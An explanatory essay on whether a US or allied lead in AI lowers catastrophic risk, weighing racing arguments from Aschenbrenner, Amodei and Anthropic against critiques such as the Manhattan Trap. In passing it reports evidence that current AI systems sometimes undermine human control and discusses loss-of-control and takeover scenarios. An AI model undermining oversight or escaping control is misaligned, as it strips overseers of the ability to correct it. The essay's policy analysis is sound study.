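# Whether a Lead in AI by a Cautious or Allied State Reduces Catastrophic Risk

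## The claim and what it depends on

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether a particular country's lead in artificial intelligence (AI) reduces catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, great-power war or permanent tyranny. One camp accepts that advanced AI could be catastrophic but expects somebody to build it anyway, and concludes that a careful or friendly country had better build it first. On this view, even capability work (research, engineering and investment that make AI systems more powerful, as opposed to safer) can reduce the risk if the right country does it. Critics answer that if two countries reason this way about each other, they will bring about the danger both wanted to avoid.

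In late 2026 the American contenders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes their Chinese competition as a rotating cast of dozens of companies, including DeepSeek. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the American lead has averaged seven months since 2023, as measured by the research group Epoch AI, and may soon grow to as much as nine.

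A lead is how far one country's best AI is ahead of a rival's, and analysts usually measure it in months. Months are an awkward unit because, if AI progress speeds up, a seven-month gap covers a larger difference in ability than it used to. A lead can therefore stay the same in months while growing in military or scientific terms. Outsiders can also compare only the models they have access to, while the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, includes systems that companies have not released.

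A race is a competition in which each side speeds up because it expects the other to. Two countries that both do a great deal of AI research are racing in this sense only if that expectation drives some of the work, and one country can speed up alone because it mistakenly believes another is racing it. This may be close to the real situation, since Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use "AGI Racing" differently, to mean the view that it serves a powerful country's own interest to speed up and build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches capable people at most mental work, before its competitors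 can. They reject this recommendation.

### Five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument for capability work in the favoured state goes like this:

1. Powerful AI is coming whoever builds it.
2. Who leads affects how dangerous it is.
3. The favoured state would handle it better than its rival.
4. Capability work in the favoured state enlarges its lead.
5. The gain from the larger lead outweighs the harm of faster progress.

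In conversation, most of this goes unspoken. The forum question *What are the arguments that support China building AGI* quotes the everyday version, "If we don't build AGI, then China will", which the questioner had met in nearly every discussion of delaying AI research. The questioner thought this far from obvious, given China's trouble getting chips and the threat that powerful AI might pose to the ruling party. China has since stayed within months of the frontier, which counts against that doubt, but it is less clear that China would have managed this alone. *China won't win the AI race*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Chinese labs keep up largely through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. If so, Americans who speed up to stay ahead of China also help Chinese labs advance faster.

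An older example of the first premise appears in a footnote to Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a classic paper in international relations. In 1903 a British army memo considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it gained a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it gained an offensive one. If both built, the advantages cancelled out and Britain had spent a lot of money for no gain. The memo recommended building. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the case in which neither side builds, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis. Anyone who assumes that AI is coming whoever builds it also leaves out the case in which no one does.

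Either the second or the third premise could be false even if the other is true. Who leads might matter enormously, but the favoured state might be the wrong one to favour. Or who leads might hardly matter, because nobody knows how to control superintelligence and the outcome would be much the same whichever state's engineers failed.

The fourth premise is uncertain because more capability work at home does not guarantee a larger lead. Rivals may copy or steal the work, hire away staff, or speed up out of alarm. A lead also lowers the risk only if somebody uses it to do so. In *Winning arms races* (2024), the essayist Gwern imagines that America gets AGI and shows it off, and China declares a national emergency and sets out to build its own within a year. America could use that year to hack the Chinese programme, get the United Nations to approve air strikes, or share the technology to buy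 China off. It could also simply enjoy very fast economic growth until the rival systems arrive. Gwern complains that people who want to win the race rarely say what they would do with the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the argument, did say. Rendall and colleagues quote his answer that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" parts of it to get safety right. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the leader will actually give up part of its lead for safety.

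The fifth premise concerns how other countries react. In *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz examines a more ambitious version of the argument, in which the goal is a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. This version depends on four claims: AI that confers such an advantage is possible; it would be good for the United States to have it; the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment; and pursuing it remains the best option after rivals respond. Mateusz finds that discussion usually focuses on the last claim and takes the others for granted.

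The safety version of the claim doesn't require world domination, since a few extra months of testing might be worth having by themselves, but it still depends on the point about rivals. Mateusz distinguishes finishing ahead of China from finishing better off than if there had been no race. The two differ because a race can leave the winner worse off than it was at the start.

### The catastrophes that a lead might prevent or cause

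Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) defines it slightly more broadly, to include cases where people passively let control slip away. The AI need not be malicious. Rendall and colleagues worry most about an AI whose goals harm people as a by-product, for instance because it uses up resources they need. The likelihood of losing control is disputed. The Singapore document cites evidence that current systems sometimes use limited abilities to undermine control, but adds that this evidence concerns component skills and does not show that the systems could cause full loss of control.

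Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written under the guidance of more than 100 experts, includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons in this category. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. For misuse, how the leader releases its models may matter more than which country it is, because nobody can recall a model's weights (the files needed to run it) once a developer publishes them.

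Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AI could lead to great-power war. It could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. Each side could misjudge the balance of power, because nobody can count AI the way they count missiles. A state might also strike first for fear that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. They are not sure about this last possibility, because it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research, although the United States did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

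The fear of lasting tyranny is that rulers with superintelligence could watch, persuade and coerce people so effectively that nobody could ever remove them. Aschenbrenner saw this as a reason to want America to lead. Rendall and colleagues think the fear is reasonable but reply that an American monopoly could serve a domestic dictator just as well.

A lead can lower some of these risks and raise others. Suppose the United States gets two years ahead and uses the time to do more testing before it builds its next system. That lowers the risk of losing control. But with no foreign equal to restrain them, whoever governs in Washington would have more power to abuse, so the risk of tyranny may rise. The effect on war could go either way. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party), points out that a country far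 behind might keep the peace because it expects to lose a war, but it might also become desperate, or refuse a lopsided bargain to save face. The essay calls all this "murky", which seems right. If the two countries are level, neither can dominate, but both have reason to skimp on testing. Evidence that a lead lowers one of these risks is therefore not enough to show that it lowers the total.

### Cautious and allied

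People may favour a lead by a particular state because it is cautious or because it is allied. A cautious state is one that would accept more delay or cost than its rival to make AI safe. An allied state is one whose interests or political values the speaker shares, whether or not it is cautious. An American and a Chinese observer could in principle agree about which country is more cautious, since that depends on what the two countries do, but they could not agree about which is allied. A Chinese official could therefore use the argument from alliance equally well to support a Chinese lead.

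Two of the essays already mentioned, both by writers from outside the United States who prefer American values, show that alliance and caution are separate reasons to favour a country's lead. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* favours an American lead for both reasons. On alliance, its author expects a future under the CCP to miss out on moral progress that a more pluralistic society could make. On caution, the author has the impression that far fewer people in China grasp the dangers of misaligned AI, and so expects a Chinese leader to put less effort into preventing an AI takeover.

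*China won't win the AI race* agrees that the Chinese state is repressive but reverses the second point, arguing that a party preoccupied with holding on to power has a strong selfish reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. The author's impression is that the party plans to put officials into agencies and companies to watch for one, while American labs have never slowed down. If AI turns out to be controllable, though, the author would probably prefer America to have it. Neither essay settles how careful either country is, because both rely on impressions and a regime may fear rogue AI without being competent to spot it. Still, the combination they disagree about, a careful hostile state and a reckless friendly one, is coherent.

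This matters because the two reasons apply to different catastrophes. A country's being democratic is some evidence about the risk of tyranny, but by itself it is very little evidence about whether the country's companies will lose control of the AI they build.

### Putting the risk in one line

Let p be the chance that the favoured state is first to build AI powerful enough to be catastrophic, r_F the risk of catastrophe if it is, and r_O the risk if the other state is. The overall risk R is

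R = p·r_F + (1 − p)·r_O

The following numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured any of these quantities. If p = 0.6, r_F = 0.10 and r_O = 0.20, then R = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14, a 14% chance of catastrophe.

If the favoured state puts more into capability work and raises p to 0.7, R falls to 0.07 + 0.06 = 0.13, which supports the argument. But if the extra speed also leaves everyone less time for safety and adds 0.02 to both conditional risks, then R = 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.15, and the favoured state has increased the risk by pulling ahead.

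The break-even rise is 0.01. In general, if the extra speed adds the same amount to both risks, that amount has to stay below the increase in p multiplied by the gap between r_O and r_F, here 0.1 × 0.1. This condition is rather demanding because the extra speed adds risk whoever comes first, while raising p by ten points changes who comes first in only one case in ten, and in that case lowers the risk only from 20% to 10%.

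A defender of the argument has a good reply, which is that p leaves out the size of the lead. A country that wins by a week and a country that wins by a year count the same in p, yet the second has far more room to be careful, and this should show up as a lower r_F. Say the longer lead brings r_F down to 0.06, because the favoured state really does spend the extra months on safety. With p at 0.7 and no penalty for speed, R is 0.042 + 0.06 = 0.102. Most of that improvement on 0.14 comes from what the leader does with its lead and only 0.01 of it from the better odds of being first. (Formal models of races tie lead, speed and safety together properly; here they are separate dials.)

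The gap between r_F and r_O can also be broken down by type of risk. Again as an illustration, suppose that under either state the risk of losing control is 0.06 and the risk of war is 0.02, while the risk from misuse is 0.01 under the favoured state and 0.02 under the other, and the risk of lasting tyranny is 0.01 and 0.10. The totals are still 0.10 and 0.20, but tyranny accounts for 0.09 of the difference. For somebody who cares only about the other three dangers, the gap is 0.01 and the break-even rise shrinks to 0.001. Two people who accept all these numbers can therefore still disagree about whether to speed up if only one of them counts tyranny.

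The formula has the same gap as the railway memo. Because p and 1 − p add up to one, it omits the case in which neither state builds the AI. Suppose there were a 10% chance of an agreement to hold off, with a remaining risk of 0.02 if it held. Starting from 0.14, R would fall to 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.128, slightly lower than the 0.13 that the favoured state reached by raising p without reducing safety. The 10% is an assumption and may not be realistic.

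The three objections in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fit this analysis fairly well. They argue that racing raises catastrophic risk much more than its supporters allow, which is a claim about how much risk speed adds. They question whether the winner could dominate the loser, which affects how much it matters who comes first. They also hold that cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, is a workable alternative, which restores the missing case.

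### The security dilemma

The argument so far has assumed that the rival does not react. It might react because of what students of international relations call a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Jervis gives the British navy as an example. Britain lived by trade and needed a fleet big enough to keep the shipping lanes open. But a fleet that size would threaten any country with a coast to raid, cargoes to seize or colonies to cut off, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, the British saw only an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis says they were half right, but overlooked what the Germans knew well, that in any quarrel Britain could take German trade and colonies hostage.

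Beijing could see an American programme to reach superintelligence early as a threat, even if its only purpose were to gain time to make the technology safe. Jervis held that the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of being exploited, and that states which can survive being cheated can wait and see. People who say that whoever gets superintelligence first will rule the world are telling the rival that waiting is too dangerous.

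In the illustration, suppose the other state responds with its own effort and p falls back from 0.7 to 0.6, while the 0.02 that haste added to both risks remains. R is then 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.16. By contrast, according to the British memo, if both sides built their railways, Britain would lose money but otherwise be no worse off.

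## The case for a lead by democracies

People who argue for an American lead usually expect China to compete whatever America does. If they are right, provoking China does little harm, because China was going to speed up anyway. Aschenbrenner took this view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought the Chinese government did not yet appreciate the importance of AGI but would once AI revenues surged and AI began to automate software engineering, and he wanted America to plan for "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". Kannegieter (2024) objected on the national security site Lawfare that Aschenbrenner's timetable, with AGI as soon as 2027, rested on assumptions that needed closer scrutiny. The part of the forecast about software engineering has held up. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reported in *The Adolescence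 of Technology* that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI.

Aschenbrenner values a lead mainly for military reasons, and his main example is the Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a one-year lead in AI would equal at least ten years of ordinary military progress, and a lead of two or three years would open a gap like the one in 1991. He thinks such a lead could even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival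 could fire them. He admits that frictions might slow this down, and the comparison depends heavily on how fast anyone can build and field what the AI designs.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei called this the "entente strategy", after the title of a forthcoming paper from the think tank RAND. He proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that backed it (the carrot). He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. At best, democracies would stay as dominant as they were when the Soviet Union fell, an outcome he called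 an "eternal 1991". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who thinks the strategy is fundamentally flawed, noted that other people privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

Scaling up quickly was part of the plan in 2024, but Amodei has put less weight on it since. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that a country can stay ahead either by accelerating or by holding its adversary back. He thought America would need to accelerate somewhat, but that the more it accelerated, the less time it would have to be careful. By January 2026 he was recommending that democracies deny China chips for a few years and use the resulting buffer to build AI more carefully. He still called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going, but in September 2026 he called for a slowdown. Anthropic's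 *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, gives the fullest account of what the company wants governments to do.

Across these writings, a lead is expected to reduce risk by giving the leader time to test, letting it set the rules, strengthening its bargaining position, and keeping dangerous tools from an authoritarian state.

### Room to test

Aschenbrenner thinks the pressure on closely matched rivals to skimp on testing will matter most during an intelligence explosion, when AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Getting through it safely might require a six-month delay at a critical moment, or moving a large share of compute (the chips and processing power that train and run AI models) from improving AI's capabilities to research on controlling it. He argues that a two-year lead would give America enough margin to do this, but that with a two-month lead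 it would have none and would almost certainly race ahead. Amodei suggested to ChinaTalk that if America were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe.

Anthropic extends the point to governments, arguing that in a close race companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing. Amodei conceded in the 2025 interview that opponents of American AI laws were "absolutely correct" to say that China would jump ahead if America simply slowed down. In his view, a country with a lead can regulate without falling behind.

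The effect of a delay for testing depends heavily on the size of the lead. A six-month delay would cut the average American lead of seven months to one month, and a 24-month lead to 18. This assumes that Chinese companies keep up their speed while American companies test. If they do depend on copying American models, they would slow down too, and the lead would shrink by less.

Even a long lead helps only if extra months of testing and research make advanced AI easier to control, and if the leader can keep its models from being stolen. Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal a finished model from a poorly guarded American laboratory, run it with less caution and reach superintelligence first, so he wanted the government to secure the laboratories before anything else.

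A lead over China does not stop American companies from racing each other. Amodei's answer is that one law can bind all the Western companies, whereas no authority governs both the United States and China. That seems right, but it helps only if legislators pass such a law. In January 2026 he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest regulation and chip controls that Anthropic had advocated.

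Perhaps the hardest problem is that the same speed that makes a lead valuable also makes it hard to give up. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive in an intelligence explosion, and a president who believed this would be very reluctant to give up six months of it.

### Rules and norms

Anthropic expects the political systems that produce the most advanced AI to shape the rules for its use everywhere. *An Alliance-Centered Approach to AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, urges democracies to set international "rules of the road" together before China and Russia spread AI for surveillance and control of information. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which countries that agreed not to build bombs received help with civilian nuclear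 power, and American military power backed the agreement.

A leading country can only spread rules that it has. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another essay from 2026, Amodei lists state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require transparency from AI companies, and calls for binding federal rules, with compulsory testing of frontier models and a government power to block dangerous ones. Until the United States adopts such rules, it can offer other countries little on safety beyond voluntary practice. It can offer more on civil liberties, since its constitution already limits searches and protects speech, although Amodei worries that AI could get around those protections.

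For a lead to give a country influence over the rules for AI, other countries also have to use its technology or want something from it. Anthropic accepts that having the best model may not ensure this. If Chinese companies sell cheaper models that are good enough, much of the world may run on those. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, reports that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can use and modify, three billion times in six months. Downloads are weak evidence of influence over rules, but they suggest that a country can have the most advanced AI without supplying the AI most people use.

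### Bargaining from strength

Aschenbrenner considers an early treaty with China fanciful. He argues that any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind might mean never catching up, so each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with so many thousands of warheads that secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. When countries have very few weapons, or technology is changing quickly, a secret crash programme could overwhelm everyone else.

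He would therefore wait until America was clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. China would accept non-proliferation and safety norms, and America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. The entente strategy ends similarly, with adversaries deciding that they are better off giving up the contest. Anthropic makes the milder claim that talks with Chinese experts on AI safety are most likely to succeed while America has a large advantage.

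For the big bargain to work, China has to prefer the deal to a last attempt at sabotage, a danger Aschenbrenner himself lists. It also has to believe that a country with overwhelming power will keep its promises after it no longer needs to. Aschenbrenner offers non-interference, but Amodei, the other main advocate, wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", as he writes in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he also imagines AI advisers in everyone's pocket that help dissidents bring down repressive governments. A Chinese leader who read both men would have good reason to doubt that the offer was safe to accept. A promise to share medicines and economic growth would be more credible, because China could check each month whether they were arriving.

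The milder claim needs less to go right, but a country far behind may not want to discuss the safety of systems it can't yet build. Amodei told ChinaTalk that, as he understood it, American officials who raised AI safety with China had found little interest. He guessed that agreements might make things 10% safer, and thought achieving more would require compelling evidence of danger to both countries. Such evidence could persuade Beijing to cooperate whether or not America was ahead.

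### Keeping the tools from an authoritarian state

Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, and some of those people eventually refuse orders. AI could take over their work. Aschenbrenner imagines robot police programmed for perfect obedience and AI systems that assess every citizen for signs of dissent, which would remove the threat of coups and uprisings. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale that human staff alone could not manage.

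Aschenbrenner says he supports freedom and democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and he trusts societies that can find and correct their mistakes. This reasoning does not depend on American values being better. A regime that nobody could remove would make its mistakes permanent.

The military half of the argument is about who gets a new ability first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. With it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the vulnerabilities. Anthropic expects a new model to reach military use within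 weeks.

A temporary lead does much more against military domination than against repression. Military strength is relative, so China is at a disadvantage for as long as it stays two years behind. But a government can watch its own citizens with any AI that is good enough, even if America's is better, and being two years behind only delays that by two years. Amodei concedes that even in a balance of power each state could repress its own people, and in a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology* he doubts that chip controls can delay China by more than a few years, after which it will make its own chips. To prevent lasting tyranny in China, then, the democracies would have to use the delay to achieve something like the bargain described above or an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, which Amodei also proposes.

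The favoured states must also refrain from using the same tools at home. Amodei supports arming democracies with AI but warns that, like an immune system, they can turn on what they protect. He would let democracies use AI for defence in any way that doesn't make them more like their adversaries, and he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He finds fully autonomous weapons harder to judge because Ukraine or Taiwan might need them, but they could also let a handful of people command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

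### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In the first of Anthropic's scenarios, the United States has tightened its export controls (limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad), and Chinese chipmakers remain years behind. Every company at the frontier is American, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. When one of these companies makes a leap like Mythos in 2028, China doesn't match it until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies sell to a small group of autocracies, while the rest of the world runs on American AI. The lead attracts allies and talented scientists, who help extend it, and the United States gains leverage over China on AI governance and trade.

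In the second scenario, the controls have stayed leaky or become looser, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China has put AI to work in its economy and army faster than America has, so it gets more out of slightly weaker models. Its hackers have broken into important infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across much of the developing world, using older chips and cheaper models that are good enough for most customers. A close race is therefore a bad outcome even if China does not win it. The gap today is also roughly a few months, so the paper in effect describes the present balance, carried forward to much more powerful AI, as a failure.

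Anthropic asks for three kinds of policy to bring about the first scenario:

- **Close the gaps in export controls.** This covers smuggling, chipmaking equipment, and foreign data centres. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is possible because American law governs the sale of chips and not their use from a distance.
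- **Stop distillation.** Congress could outlaw the practice, which Chinese companies carry on through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and could make it easier for American companies to share information about who is doing it.
- **Promote American AI abroad**, so that other countries build on it before they commit themselves to Chinese systems.

Two of these hold China back and the third is mostly about sales. None involves American companies training more powerful models sooner. This is a strength, because in the illustration from the first section, America could improve its odds of being first and lengthen its lead without adding the penalty for haste. It also means someone could accept the whole programme and still oppose more capability work in America. The restrictions could still lead China to try harder. Anthropic argues that Beijing was already investing heavily in chips before the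 controls began, and that a large advantage in compute will persist.

Anthropic is much vaguer about what the leader would do with 12 to 24 months. It speaks of "breathing room" for setting rules, and the paper warns that close competition would discourage testing. The paper also finds that Chinese companies are behind American ones on safety practice. But it does not propose using any of the lead to slow development, and in its good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. The idea of using the lead to proceed more cautiously comes from Amodei's essays and interviews. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason to look for support elsewhere but does not make its argument wrong.

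### Winning as the security

A stronger version of the argument holds that winning itself makes the world safe, so the leader doesn't need to use its lead for anything. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued this in June 2023. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes him as saying that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not, under a heading that warned against pursuing AI with less than "maximum force and speed". He closed with "We win, they lose," according to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023).

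Andreessen does not fear loss of control, because he thinks AI is no more likely than a toaster to decide to kill people. On this view, moving faster does not add to that risk, so raising the favoured state's chance of coming first is a clear gain. His argument is consistent, but it won't reassure people who think AI might escape human control, because they reject its premise.

People who do fear loss of control can reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei contrasted a bipolar world, in which both America and China have powerful AI, with a unipolar one, in which only America and its allies do. He thought parity might not last, since China could put more of its talent and money into military uses. In the unipolar world, AI that helps to build better AI might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. If leads compound like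 this, a month spent on testing sets a country back by far more than a month, and losing may be permanent, so a rather high risk of accidents could seem worth taking. Amodei does not draw that conclusion, and he says only that a durable lead is possible. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* responds that its writer, if forced to choose, would take an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one, but that these are not the only choices.

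Leavy used the harder version of this argument against Amodei in September 2026, after Amodei had proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies and checks before each new model. Leavy sees two ways to win: reach superintelligence first, or publish the free models on which everyone else builds. He says a slowdown would endanger both and calls it self-sabotage. But the two goals conflict, because if American companies publish the weights of their best models, Chinese companies can download them and the lead shrinks. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that he did not want a very powerful model to reach China, either by theft or by release.

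### The view from an allied country

A Canadian or Japanese government might want America to lead in AI even if it doubted American caution, because its own country could not realistically lead. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites estimates that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, and that five American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. No coalition of middle powers could match that spending. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute of international affairs, adds that a country wanting full control of its AI would need every layer of the supply chain, and one or two firms control several of those layers.

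American allies may not want a world with no leader either. They cannot stop the United States and China from building AI, so for them "no leader" probably means a close race between the two. In Anthropic's second scenario, Chinese hackers get into the infrastructure of most countries, including allies. A state that already relies on American protection might reasonably prefer the United States to be well ahead.

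In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, defend one another with AI, and spread its economic benefits, for example by aligning their rules for approving new drugs. In exchange, they would deny adversaries access to the supply chain, adopt compatible safety standards, and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. He also wants life outside the coalition to become "less and less attractive", which would put pressure on any country that hoped to stay neutral. Something like the supply-chain part already exists in "Pax Silica", an agreement on the minerals AI needs that the United States signed with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to AFP's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* (2025).

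An ally loses some trade with China, but it mainly gives up control, because the leader decides when to grant it access to the best AI. Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026) reported that after Mythos appeared, Canada, the European Union and Japan, all friends of the leading country, were among the governments that had to ask for access so that they could protect their financial systems. Mark Carney, the Canadian leader, had warned in January against middle powers being "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the giant companies that run the data centres). Allies also invest in the leader's AI companies. The Loop's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* finds that European private equity and venture capital firms put $6.8 billion into local AI companies in 2025 and almost as much, $6.21 billion, into American ones.

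The ally's fallback may also get worse as the lead grows. oiip observes that free models have repeatedly caught up with the frontier within months, which is the main thing keeping smaller countries close to it. Measures that stop Chinese companies from copying American models would probably also weaken some of the free models. Chatham House (2026) is more hopeful about independence and suggests that high defence spending could help smaller powers catch up or find profitable niches, though in a more fragmented and militarised market.

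American companies and officials would decide how long to test an American AI, but allies would share the consequences if the company developing it lost control. An ally's influence over that decision depends on what it can withhold from the United States. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have some influence because the American lead in compute relies on companies such as ASML, Samsung and TSMC. An ally without such an industry has to rely on the United States being careful.

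## The case that racing for a lead raises the risk

Most critics of racing agree with its supporters that superintelligence may come soon, that a hostile state with a monopoly on it would be terrible, and that people could lose control of it. But they think a country that speeds up to get there first makes war and loss of control more likely, and that being first is less valuable than it looks. Several of their objections depend on how hard alignment is, that is, how hard it is to get AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. If alignment turns out to be easy, some of these objections become much weaker, while others get stronger.

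### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the racers' own assumptions, if true, make racing a mistake. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme to build AGI, like the Manhattan Project. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended one in November 2024.

On their account, racing to superintelligence makes sense only if it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in power, because rivals could keep pace or see the threat coming and interfere if progress were gradual. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or the losing side could still threaten to destroy the winner's cities. Governments must also understand this and act rationally to survive, since a government that didn't understand it would have no reason to race.

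Beijing or Moscow would expect the American programme to leave them defenceless if it succeeded. They would also think they had to act before then, because nothing they did afterwards would work. So they might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and gamble that Washington would keep the war limited.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons America's rivals might not attack its programme, and reject them all. Rivals might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and America would not need to race either. America might hide the programme, but anything so large would show up in electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or rivals might hold off because they expect to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety. If rivals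 can steal the work, America loses its lead, but preventing theft gives them more reason to attack. Gathering the work into a few heavily guarded sites would make it harder to steal but easier to bomb.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that America need not race while its rivals are unaware. A state might want to get far ahead before its rival notices, and Aschenbrenner expected China to be slow at first and fully committed later. In that case a quiet head start is a coherent plan, though publishing essays about it undermines the secrecy it requires.

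The argument also shows only that an attack could be rational. Rendall and colleagues agree with most of the conclusion but have doubts about preventive war. They think it would become much more likely, though, if one side could see that the other's AI was in an intelligence explosion. They add that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, more likely to end in war. Superintelligence doesn't have to be decisive for any of this to happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the mere impression that AI can find a country's nuclear submarines might be enough to put that country on hair-trigger alert.

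In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues, by contrast, that accelerating AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. AI might well help governments monitor arms agreements and misread each other less often, but slower development would bring the same benefits later.

If America wins the race without a war, it still has to control the AI it has built. An AI that can overpower every other army can probably overpower America's too. If it becomes that powerful suddenly, control methods that worked on weaker systems may fail, with little time to develop new ones. Katzke and Futerman claim that loss of control is more likely in a world where racing brings an advantage than in one where it doesn't, which seems right. They take no position on how likely it is overall.

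Suppose America also keeps control of the system. Whoever runs it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans that America has over China. Soldiers might refuse orders to carry out a coup. To be as much of an obstacle, the AI would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Working out how to do that would take time and public scrutiny, and a secret crash programme lacks both.

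America has to get past war, loss of control and domestic tyranny one after another. If its chance of getting past each were 80%, a figure invented for illustration, its chance of getting past all three would be about 51%.

The trap applies only to people who think winning the race would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from keeping a general technological advantage, so someone who only wants a few extra months for testing can avoid the trap.

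### Whether restraint hands over the lead

Supporters of racing can reply that 51% is better than whatever happens if China wins, and that China will carry on if America stops. Katzke and Futerman present this argument fairly, using an example. Suppose America is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead and either lose control or dominate America. A government that cares only about its own survival, and considers domination no better than extinction, will build it, accepting a 10% risk to everybody to avoid a 20% risk to itself. It would hold back only if the 20% risk fell below 10%, and Katzke and Futerman think an agreement that each side could verify would achieve this.

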